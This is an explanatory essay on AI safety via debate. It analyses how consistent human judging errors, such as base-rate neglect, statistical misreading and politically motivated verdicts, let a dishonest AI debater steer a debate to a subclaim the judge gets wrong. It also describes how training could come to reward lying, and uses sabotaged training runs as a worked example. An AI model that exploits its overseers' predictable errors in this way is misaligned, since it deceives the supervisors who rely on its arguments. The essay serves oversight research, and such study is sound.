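# Systematic judge error on particular kinds of claim in AI safety via debate

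## How a debate comes down to one subclaim, and how consistent judging errors can decide it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Debate is meant to make false answers hard to defend, because an equally capable opponent is rewarded for exposing them. If this works, a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that outperform their supervisors.

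Each move in a debate narrows the dispute until the human judge has only one small claim to settle. Training can tolerate occasional errors on such claims if they lean in no particular direction. But if judges consistently err in the same direction on one kind of claim, a debater defending the wrong answer can try to steer the dispute toward a claim of that kind. Examples might include claims about probability, claims tied to political values, and true claims that sound false.

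### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the paper's central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the three leave it to experiments to determine whether this holds in any given setting.

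"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by pointing out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob regains it by replying that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither debater mentions the beaches or the time of year. A debater who abandons a line of argument halfway and tries another ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses.

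All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a tree too large to show in full, and a debate follows a single path down it. The path can stand for the whole tree because each debater could take any branch and chose the best one. A debater who loses on her best branch would have lost on the others too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a single professional move can still watch one game, count the score and learn something about who plays better. The score in Go is never wrong, but a debate judge can be, and a debater's best branch is whichever one ends in a favourable verdict, even if that verdict is mistaken.

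Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many prime numbers lie below 1,024. The true count is 172, but Alice claims 173. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which leaves the rest for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until, after ten halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for ranges so large that nobody could count the primes directly. The judge only has to add, subtract and check the one number left at the end.

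Alice, the proponent, defends the claim, and Bob, the opponent, attacks it; either may be the dishonest one. A decomposition is the set of subclaims a debater offers to support a larger claim. A leaf is a subclaim at the end of the chain, which the judge assesses directly, and the crux is the subclaim that the outcome depends on. In the typical later design, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the debaters also focus on a single branch, and the human judge rules only on the final sub-problem. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Alice wins at the leaf if her answer matches the human judgment and Bob wins otherwise, so the truth affects the result only through the judge.

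Irving and colleagues also offer a theorem. With perfect play and a judge who can check simple statements quickly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who merely checks a single debater's answer reaches only the smaller class NP. The debate takes the logical form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

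In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, until the judge H looks at the question q and the exchange and returns "true". H is applied only once, at the end. Before that, two strong players search for inputs on which H returns what they want, including any inputs on which H errs. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves out such errors, since it models judges as limited but "free of error".

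### Two ways to steer

Crux steering means choosing arguments or challenges so that the debate turns on a subclaim that suits the debater. Either role allows it.

In the first case, the proponent is dishonest, and a person who judges numbers by eye replaces the flawless primality test. Alice's false total contains one prime too many, and she decides where to put it. She loses at once if she puts it at 90, but she might win if she puts it at 91, which looks prime to many people. Bob, who is honest, has to follow the false count down to 91 and accept the verdict, because every other count Alice gave is true.

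Here he can easily recover by showing that 91 is 7 times 13, which the judge can check by multiplying. Steering becomes a serious problem when a claim has no such short demonstration, or when the demonstration doesn't convince the judge.

Now suppose Alice is honest and her total of 172 is right, while Bob is dishonest. Bob needs a true subclaim that the judge will reject. A judge who half-remembers a rule that primes are odd will reject the claim that 2 is prime, so Bob challenges the lower half, then the lower half of that, until the debate reaches 2. He doesn't have to build a false argument of his own, because in the game as Irving and colleagues set it up, a debater can win by showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many good ones the opponent has made. They need this rule because a short debate could not otherwise stand for a large tree of subclaims, but it also means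 that a sound case loses if the judge wrongly rejects one step.

An honest proponent has more room to avoid the judge's errors than an honest opponent does, because the proponent may be able to choose a different decomposition. For example, the claim that a software change is safe might rest on an estimate of the probability of failure or on a test that anyone can rerun, and a proponent who knows that judges mishandle probabilities can choose the test. (Alice can't do this in the prime-counting game, because the rules fix how she must split the range.) An honest opponent has no such choice. If a false conclusion follows validly from its subclaims, at least one of them must be false, and a careful liar will use exactly one false subclaim. Bob must attack that subclaim wherever Alice placed it. When he does, she breaks it down in turn and chooses where to hide the next false subclaim. He could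 instead attack a true subclaim that the judge is likely to reject, and might win that way, but training would then have rewarded him for a false objection.

Still, the honest proponent's choice of tree is limited, because Bob picks the path and so every leaf must be safe. For example, a tree that splits each claim into three subclaims, four times over, has 81 leaves. If each leaf independently has a 5% chance of being a type of claim that judges handle badly, the chance that the tree contains none is 0.95 to the power of 81, or about 1.6%. In practice such claims will cluster by subject, so some trees will contain many and others none. But a type of claim that is rare among questions in general can still appear somewhere in the trees of most debates.

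Crux steering resembles the better-known obfuscated arguments problem, which is a limit on the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater in recursive debate can break an easy problem into subproblems so hard that the opponent fails to find the flaw, even when he knows there is one. In crux steering, Bob correctly identifies the flaw but the judge still rules against him, so a stronger Bob would help only if he were better at changing the judge's mind.

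A judge may often make one of these mistakes and rarely the other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study with language models as judges, sorts errors into endorsing a wrong proposer and rejecting a correct one. In one set of 120 cases in a debate format with opening statements only, the judge erred 9.2% of the time, and every error was an endorsement of a wrong proposer. In a set of 988 cases in the same format, it erred 22.6% of the time, and the errors were split almost evenly between the two kinds. Because these are machine verdicts on whole answers, they are weak evidence of how people judge a single subclaim. They do suggest that a judge's overall accuracy can hide which mistake the judge is more likely to make, which a debater would want to know.

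### What a low average can hide

Random error has no consistent direction. Suppose a judge flips one verdict in ten, whatever the subject. An honest debater who deserves to win still wins 90% of the time, so over many debates training favours honesty. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question.

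The following figures are invented, to show the size of the effect. A judge errs on 2% of ordinary questions and on 60% of questions of one particular type, and that type makes up 5% of the questions that people normally bring. The judge's overall error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 1.9% + 3.0% = 4.9%

Most people would call a judge with about 95% accuracy good. An auditor who drew 1,000 questions at random would expect to find 49 mistakes, 30 of them among the 50 questions of the type the judge is weak on, but would notice the pattern only by sorting the questions by type.

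If the dishonest side steers every debate to the weak type, always towards claims on which the judge's usual mistake helps it, the error rate rises from 4.9% to 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed. If it manages this in only half of the debates, the rate is 31%. The rate rises because the debaters have changed the mix of questions the judge receives. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, calls the questions that people would ordinarily receive the natural distribution, and those that reach them once trained debaters choose what to argue about the induced distribution.

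At 60%, the liar also wins steered debates more often than the honest debater, so training encourages lying. Both debaters state their answers before the argument begins, and a well-trained pair can foresee how it would end. Each debater then does best by opening with the false answer, so they agree and the judge has no dispute to decide.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one response to bias. A panel of 11 judges who decide independently, each with the same error rates as before, is wrong when six or more of them are wrong.

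| | One judge | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 2% | about 3 in 100 million |
| The weak type | 60% | 75% |
| Natural mix of questions | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Every debate steered to the weak type | 60% | 75% |

The panel is close to perfect on ordinary questions but does worse than any single member on the weak type. Its average over the natural mix of questions still improves, so anyone who looked only at that average would conclude that the panel had helped.

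This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Majority votes can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) warns, in connection with debate, that they can also make weakly bad judgments worse. The effect depends on whether each judge is wrong about that kind of claim more than half the time. With an error rate of 40% on the weak type, the same panel would have cut the error to about 25%.

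The table also assumes that the judges err independently, each with a 60% chance of error on every question of the weak type. If all 11 share one misconception and get the same 60% of those questions wrong, voting leaves the panel's error rate at 60%. This is more dangerous than the 60% figure suggests, because a debater who learns to recognise the questions the panel gets wrong can win every time.

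### A judge with the wrong prior

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate in which one can state a judge's bias exactly. In their simplest version a world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f of those features. Both debaters see the whole world. They take turns revealing features, N apiece, and cannot lie about them. The judge begins with a prior π, a probability distribution over possible worlds, updates it on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate:

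f̂ = E_π[ f | revealed features ]

The debater whose answer lies closer to f̂ wins.

Even a judge with a perfectly accurate prior can fail. The truth wins when f depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone, but when f depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible in the worst world. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question where this happens. Some are unfair, because if a claim is true only when K features all equal 1, the honest debater must reveal all K while the liar only has to keep quiet about them. Some are unstable, so each new feature swings the judge to the opposite view, which favours the last speaker. Others invite distraction, because a liar can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest debater must spend a turn on the solution. In a footnote, they add that behaviour they derive for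 worst-case worlds might become the norm with a biased judge.

Kovařík and Carey represent such a judge by replacing π with a different distribution, π̃, and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged, so the judge still updates correctly but from the wrong starting beliefs. They leave to future work the consequences of this change and the question of how gracefully debate degrades as judges depart from the ideal.

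One of their special cases shows where it might lead. When the features are independent pieces of evidence on a yes-or-no question, the judge's belief, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, is a plain sum:

final log-odds = p₀ + ev₁ + ev₂ + … + evₙ

Here p₀ is the judge's belief before the debate, and each ev is the weight of one argument, measured as the logarithm of how many times as likely that evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the weightiest arguments for their own side.

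If only p₀ is wrong, the honest debater starts behind by a fixed amount. For example, if the judge begins at 9 to 1 against the truth when even odds would be right, the honest debater needs two extra arguments that each triple the odds in favor of the truth to draw level. With enough turns and evidence, the honest debater can make up that gap. But if the judge overweights a certain *kind* of evidence, some of the ev terms are too large, and the damage grows with every argument of that kind. Kovařík and Carey do not take the calculation this far, but it follows from their account of good play, in which debaters choose arguments by the weight the judge will give them. Debaters will therefore use the overrated arguments first, even if they have no theory of human bias.

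Kovařík and Carey separate failures that come from the judge "being imperfect in predictable ways" from outright manipulation, in which a debater finds a "bug" in the human judge or resorts to bribes and threats. Crux steering requires only that the judge err predictably. Every statement in a steered debate can be calm, relevant and even true, except for the one step or objection that the judge gets wrong.

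### Weak judges, and debaters who exploit the weakness

Both this model and the worked example assume debaters skilled enough to find the judge's weak type of claim. Whether training produces such debaters is a separate question from whether judges have a weak type, and an experiment that answers only one can easily seem to answer both.

To show that judges err, a researcher must count their mistakes on questions with known answers. To show that the errors are systematic, the researcher must also sort the mistakes by kind of claim and find that they tend to go in the same direction. Neither result shows that a debater will exploit the pattern. To test that, the researcher must train or select debaters against the judge, then check whether more of their debates end on the kind of claim the judge tends to get wrong and whether dishonest answers win more often as a result.

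*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical strategies that the experimenters deliberately introduced give one side an advantage with human judges. A positive result would show that judges are susceptible to these strategies, but not whether debaters find them when their only instruction is to win. An experiment could also underestimate the problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that a test with randomly picked debaters might find that honesty wins, and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully.

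There is reason to expect debaters to exploit consistent judging errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This argument is based on how training works, not on measurements of debaters.

Irving and colleagues took a measurement of this kind in 2018, on a toy problem. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. They then had two debaters choose three pixels each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both debaters were search programs that could test thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the dishonest debater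 could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best.

The network's errors on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but its remaining errors in the debates were concentrated on false claims of 8 and 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

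Strong players found the weak spots of a fixed judge even though total error fell by almost three quarters. But the judge was a network, and the players had unlimited access to it, which no debater will have to a person. Choosing pixels is also much simpler than choosing how to break an argument into subclaims. How far the result applies to human judges depends on whether their weak spots are as consistent as the network's were on 8s and 9s.

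## Statistical subclaims

Claims about probability are the clearest candidate for a type of claim that judges get wrong in a known direction. Irving and colleagues touched on the difficulty in 2018 when they discussed the rule that a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points. The rule suits a chain of reasoning, in which every step must hold, better than a case built from many weak clues, in which the other clues still count after one is refuted. They therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They want experiments before anyone relies on such debates, since "probabilistic arguments are often difficult for humans to judge".

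Suppose Alice offers five independent clues, each twice as likely to turn up if her claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, together they raise the odds to 32 to 1. Bob gains nothing by pointing out that one clue is weak, because Alice has already said so. He has to argue that "twice as likely" is too high, and the judge must then rule on that number. Stating the strength of each clue protects honest cases from easy refutations, but it also gives the judge more claims about probability to decide.

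### One flagged run

Suppose a company trains AI models in many runs, and one run in 1,000 contains sabotage. A detector flags every sabotaged run, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. If the detector flags a run, how likely is it that the run contains sabotage?

Many people answer 95%. The right answer is about 2%, which is easiest to see by counting what happens in 100,000 runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
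|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 5,095 | 94,905 | 100,000 |

Only 100 of the 5,095 flagged runs contain sabotage. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(sabotage | flag) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0196

A judge can make at least two mistakes that lead to a 95% probability that a flagged run was sabotaged. One is the inverse fallacy, confusing the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Here 5% of sound runs are flagged, and the judge concludes that 5% of flagged runs are sound. The other is base-rate neglect, ignoring how common sabotage is. A flag is 20 times as likely for a sabotaged run as for a sound one, so a judge who starts from even odds ends at 20 to 1, or 95.2%.

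Suppose Alice wants the company to throw away a sound run. She claims that the run almost certainly contains sabotage and offers three subclaims: the detector flagged it, the detector has the error rates given above, and a flagged run is therefore 95% likely to contain sabotage. The first two are true, so Bob must contest the third. If the debate stops there and the judge relies on intuition, Alice wins. A dishonest Bob can also exploit the judge's mistake when an honest Alice says the run is probably sound, by challenging just her statement that only 2% of flagged runs contain sabotage.

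Ignoring the base rate can also lead a judge to miss sabotage. Suppose 90% of the runs from a suspect source contain sabotage, and a poorer detector misses a fifth of them while still flagging 5% of sound runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it fails to flag 180 sabotaged ones and 95 sound ones, so an unflagged run still has a 65% chance of containing sabotage. A judge who ignored the base rate would put the chance at about 17%. The judge therefore trusts the test result too much whether or not the run is flagged, and a debater can use this error to make a sound run look sabotaged or a sabotaged run look sound.

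In Kovařík and Carey's model, base-rate neglect is an error in p₀, the judge's starting belief. The judge in the first example starts at even odds when the correct odds are 999 to 1 against sabotage. An honest debater would need seven independent arguments, each tripling the odds against sabotage, to close that gap with further evidence. Correcting the starting belief would be much quicker, if the judge accepts the correction.

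### What doctors and trial judges answer

The detector problem is a relabeled version of a medical one. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues described to 60 students and doctors at Harvard a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, and asked them for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Eleven of the 60 gave the right answer and 27 said 95%, according to NEJM CardioExchange's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011). More than half of the 49 wrong answers were the same number, which random error would not produce.

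*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues, 2014) repeated the study 36 years later with the same question and found much the same result. The 61 participants were a convenience sample from one hospital, mostly attending physicians and more junior hospital doctors. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 were right and that the most common answer was again 95%. The question omits how often the test detects the disease when it is present, and Manrai and colleagues assumed that it always does. A less sensitive test would push the true figure below 2%, so the omission can't excuse the popular answer.

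In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, nearly all of them doctors. One question used the same figures as the detector example: a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was 95%, and at least three quarters answered 95% or higher.

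Morgan and colleagues also described ordinary patients to practitioners and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test, which helps locate the errors. After a positive mammogram in a woman with no special risk factors, the median estimate for breast cancer was 50%, against 3% to 9% in the medical literature. Much of that error was present before the test, when practitioners put the risk at 5% instead of 0.2% to 0.3%. They also gave far too much weight to a positive exercise stress test. Their answers implied that it multiplied the odds of heart disease by 21, whereas the evidence supports a factor between 2 and 2.7. For urine cultures, they gave a positive result the correct weight, but their final estimates were far too high because their initial estimates were too high. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, p₀, the weights of evidence, or both can be wrong, depending on the test.

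Judges' confidence in a wrong answer also matters, because a debater has to change their minds. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight Bayesian diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students and asked how certain they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. On a scale from −4 for a certain wrong answer to +4 for a certain right one, students averaged −0.83 and physicians −0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 19 senior physicians did better than the 11 residents, but both groups were small. People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers also did better on these problems, which suggests one way to choose debate judges.

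Trial judges resemble debate judges more than doctors do, because they hear two sides and rule. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested US federal magistrate judges for several well-known errors of judgment in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), and discussed the results again in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). In one problem, a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently 1 time in 1,000. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one 1% of the time. The judges chose among four ranges for the probability that negligence caused the accident.

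The correct figure is 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the range from 0 to 25%, which contains it, and about the same share chose 76% to 100%. Guthrie and colleagues call this performance admirable compared with that of doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical problem. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the judges did, since picking one of the four ranges at random would be right a quarter of the time, while the doctors had to produce a number. The multiple-choice format is more informative about debate, because a debate judge at a leaf also chooses between answers that others have supplied.

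Guthrie and colleagues also describe a study in which judges resisted another error, hindsight bias, on a problem involving the complex law on police searches. They suggest that the visible complexity may have alerted those judges to the need for careful reasoning. If so, debate could remove that cue, because it narrows a dispute until the last claim looks simple, such as "the detector is 95% accurate, so the flag is 95% likely to be right".

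"Statistical claims" is too broad to be a useful claim type, because the evidence above doesn't show that people misjudge all statistics in one direction. The evidence of a consistent direction is strong for a narrower type, the probability of a rare cause given a positive result. Thompson and Schumann (1987), who studied how people interpret statistical evidence at trial, note that people tend to underweight base rates, but that no study had yet directly tested whether they do the same with incidence rates, such as how common a matching blood type is.

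### The Sally Clark trial

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician who testified for the prosecution, had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one such death in a family without the main risk factors.

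The figure was misleading in two ways. Squaring is valid only if the two deaths are independent, and siblings share genes and a home, so one cot death may make another more likely. Even if 1 in 73 million had been accurate, it would have been the probability of two cot deaths, but the jury needed the probability of murder given that two babies had died. Murdering two infants is also extremely rare. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 73 million such families, one loses two babies to cot death and another loses two to murder. If those are the only possible causes, a family with two dead babies is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Someone who hears only "1 in 73 million" may commit the inverse fallacy again by taking it as the chance that Clark was innocent.

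The figure's effect on the verdict is harder to establish. The trial judge warned the jury against convicting on statistics, and the jurors also heard a great deal of disputed medical evidence. Juries give no reasons, and English law forbids jurors to disclose their deliberations. In 2000 the Court of Appeal recognised the flaws in the figure but thought the figure had made no difference, and upheld the convictions. A second appeal succeeded in 2003, mainly because a prosecution pathologist had failed to disclose the results of laboratory tests, but the judges also suspected that the figure might have had a major effect on the jury.

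The case shows that such a number can go uncorrected until the verdict, even with opposing counsel and a warning from the judge. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, since people remember this trial because it went wrong. It is also not evidence of crux steering. Meadow was an expert witness with a bad argument, and the prosecution had not learned from thousands of earlier trials which numbers persuade juries, whereas a trained debater would have had that practice.

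### Restating the claim as counts

A possible remedy is to present the numbers as counts, as in the table of 100,000 runs. These counts are natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* defines as counts that preserve base rates. A person given percentages must combine three numbers that refer to different groups (all runs, sabotaged runs and sound runs). Counts taken from a single population already include the base rate, so the person only has to divide 100 by 5,095.

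In an early test, according to NEJM CardioExchange, Cosmides and Tooby gave the original Harvard question to 25 Stanford undergraduates, and three got it right. When they reworded it to use counts, 19 of 25 did. Some of that gain may have come from other changes, because they also added that the test is always positive for someone who has the disease.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of such research. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, give the main result of McDowell and Jacobs's full 2017 meta-analysis: 4% of people solve these problems when the information comes as probabilities, and 24% when it comes as natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues then studied the errors people make with natural frequencies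 and found that many convert them back into probabilities before they start. Hefter and colleagues add that the benefit of natural frequencies depends on a person's education and skill with numbers.

How much this helps in a debate depends on which result applies there. If the judge were still wrong 76% of the time and always sided with the liar when wrong, training would still reward the false claim, whereas at the Stanford students' 76% success rate it would reward the honest answer. People in these experiments worked alone, but a debate judge has someone to do the arithmetic. Bob can say that out of 100,000 runs 100 contain sabotage, and that the detector flags all of those plus 5% of the other 99,900, for 5,095 flags in all. If Alice disputes a step, the judge can check it with a calculator. Bob has replaced a leaf that people judge badly with several that they judge well, as he did by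 showing that 91 is 7 times 13. But no one in those experiments faced a skilled opponent defending 95%, so the published success rates could be too high or too low for a debate.

Bob also needs a turn in which to restate the claim. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, an exchange ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide. Under that rule, Bob can always restate the claim. But their formal game also limits the number of statements, so a dishonest Alice can hold back the 95% figure until the last round, when Bob can only contest it. A fixed-length protocol could address this by reserving a final turn for restating the disputed subclaim.

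Alice can also use counts. She might say that the detector flags all of 1,000 sabotaged runs but only 50 of 1,000 sound runs. Both statements are true, and together they suggest that about 95% of flags are correct. But these counts are not natural frequencies, because she has taken equal numbers of sabotaged and sound runs and so discarded the base rate. Telling judges to prefer counts would therefore not be enough; they would need to insist on counts drawn from one realistic population.

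Choosing the base rate is a harder problem. The example stipulates that 1 run in 1,000 contains sabotage, but the true rate for a new AI system may be unknown, and the debaters can argue over which earlier systems to compare it with. If Alice says that 1 run in 2 contains sabotage, she can do the rest of the arithmetic correctly and still get 95%. Bob must then dispute the 1 in 2, and arithmetic can't settle that dispute. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study made most of their errors in estimating the base rate, before they saw any test result. Restating a claim as counts helps the judge combine the numbers, but does little to show whether the base rate is right.

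Irving and colleagues' digit experiment did not measure how well judges rule on statistical subclaims, and neither did *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which a language model ruled on whole answers. An experiment could ask human judges to rule on the flagged run after a short debate, with the correct answer known to the experimenters. One group would hear only percentages, a second would hear an honest debater convert them to counts, and a third would hear the conversion followed by a dishonest reply. The share of judges in the third group who still chose 95% would show whether the conversion helps even when an opponent disputes it.

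## Subclaims tied to values and political identity

The flagged-run problem is not political, and most people who get it wrong err in the same direction. On a factual claim about vaccines or gun laws, which still has a right answer, judges may err in opposite directions, each towards the answer that suits their own political side. A claim that a certain risk is acceptable may have no right answer, in which case it is unclear what would count as a judging error.

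### What counts as an error

A verdict on a factual claim with political associations is an error if it differs from the truth, as with any other fact, but the direction of the error depends on the judge. In an invented example, a true claim is unwelcome to one of two political camps. Judges from that camp reject it 60% of the time, and judges from the other camp reject it 10% of the time. If each camp supplies half of all judges, a randomly chosen judge is wrong 35% of the time, and a majority of 11 independent judges chosen at random is wrong about 15% of the time. If all 11 come from the camp that dislikes the claim, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, the same rate as the earlier panel on its weak type of claim.

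A politically mixed panel can outvote an error that is systematic within one camp. A debater gains a lot from knowing a single judge's politics, but to mislead a mixed panel, the debater has to find a claim that most judges in every camp get wrong, or one that a single camp gets wrong almost every time.

Whether a risk is acceptable is not a matter of fact, but a judge can still be wrong in weaker senses. A judge who approves a treatment because it saves 900 patients in 1,000, and rejects another because it kills 100 in 1,000, has made at least one mistake, since the risk is the same. A judge can also give a quick verdict and withdraw it after more thought. If a rule allows no more than one failure in 10,000 tasks, a judge who accepts one in 2,000 has misapplied it. Such an error is systematic if, for example, judges always accept more risk when told how many patients survive rather than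 how many die. Two judges can disagree about a value without either making any of these errors.

### Sceptics and believers judge COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people with strong prior beliefs. They chose 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One false claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work.

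Each judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then argued opposite sides for three rounds. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. Judges could question the AI systems but could not open the sources they cited. Afterwards the judges answered again. Each format produced 448 sessions, with these rates of correct answers:

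| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, instead measure how much higher final accuracy was after debate than after a single adviser. The mainstream figure is so large because single advisers often misled mainstream judges. When these judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% ended with the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. The comparison also favours debate somewhat, because the debate sessions came second and used only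 the 51 of the 68 judges whom the researchers had picked for thoughtful engagement in the earlier sessions.

Debate barely changed the accuracy gap between mainstream and sceptical judges, which was 2.2 points before and 2.1 after. But that gap is a poor measure of error linked to belief. If sceptics wrongly accept claims that masks fail as often as mainstream judges wrongly accept claims that masks work, the two groups score the same, yet a debater who knows a judge's views can exploit either bias. Detecting this would require splitting each group's verdicts by whether the true answer suited its beliefs, but Rahman and colleagues report accuracy for each group as a whole. Some of the claims they tested also have little to do with politics, such as one about how flight helped bats evolve defences against viruses.

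The figures on confidence come closer to showing a gap that a debater could exploit. Each debate ran for three rounds, with one debater arguing for the truth. Judges who began with a wrong answer and low confidence moved to the right answer in 61.5% of sessions, but those who began wrong with a confidence of 70 or more did so in only 33.3%. Political identity is one plausible source of such confidence, and a dishonest debater would benefit from steering towards claims that judges are confidently wrong about.

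Nobody had trained these debaters to do that, and they didn't know what the human judges believed. In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave language models the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants and had them act as judges. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% when they did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowing a judge's beliefs helps a liar more than it helps an honest debater, because prompting a model to argue is different from training it to win. The simulated judges also matched the human judges poorly, agreeing with them on 66.1% of debate verdicts when chance would give 50%.

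### The same figures about skin cream and gun laws

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested whether politics sways people less when the claim they are judging comes down to arithmetic, using a table of results that is easy to misread. The example below has the same form but uses invented figures.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
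|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 105 | 20 | 84% |

Some participants saw a table of results for a skin cream used to treat a rash. More than twice as many people improved with the cream as without it, so a hasty reader concludes that it works. However, a smaller percentage improved with the cream than without it, and participants had to work out the percentages for themselves. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime fell or rose, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

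People who scored high on numeracy, or skill with numbers, did better than others on the skin-cream version. On the gun version, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues compared two explanations of public disputes over risk. The first is that people lack knowledge and reason poorly. The second, which they call the identity-protective cognition thesis, is that cultural conflict disables abilities people otherwise have. They took the result to favour the second. On their account, a numerate person who likes the answer the data seem to support at first glance stops there, while one who dislikes it works out the percentages and finds the reason to reject it.

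If numerate people are more biased when they read political data, choosing debate judges for their mathematical skill would help with base rates but could make matters worse on political claims. The evidence for this bias has weakened, though. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, used a similar design and found that politics biased people's reading of the data in general, but did not find that numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected that their study differed from his in sample size and in how widely the participants varied in numeracy and ideology. According to *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the correspondence, Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged the point.

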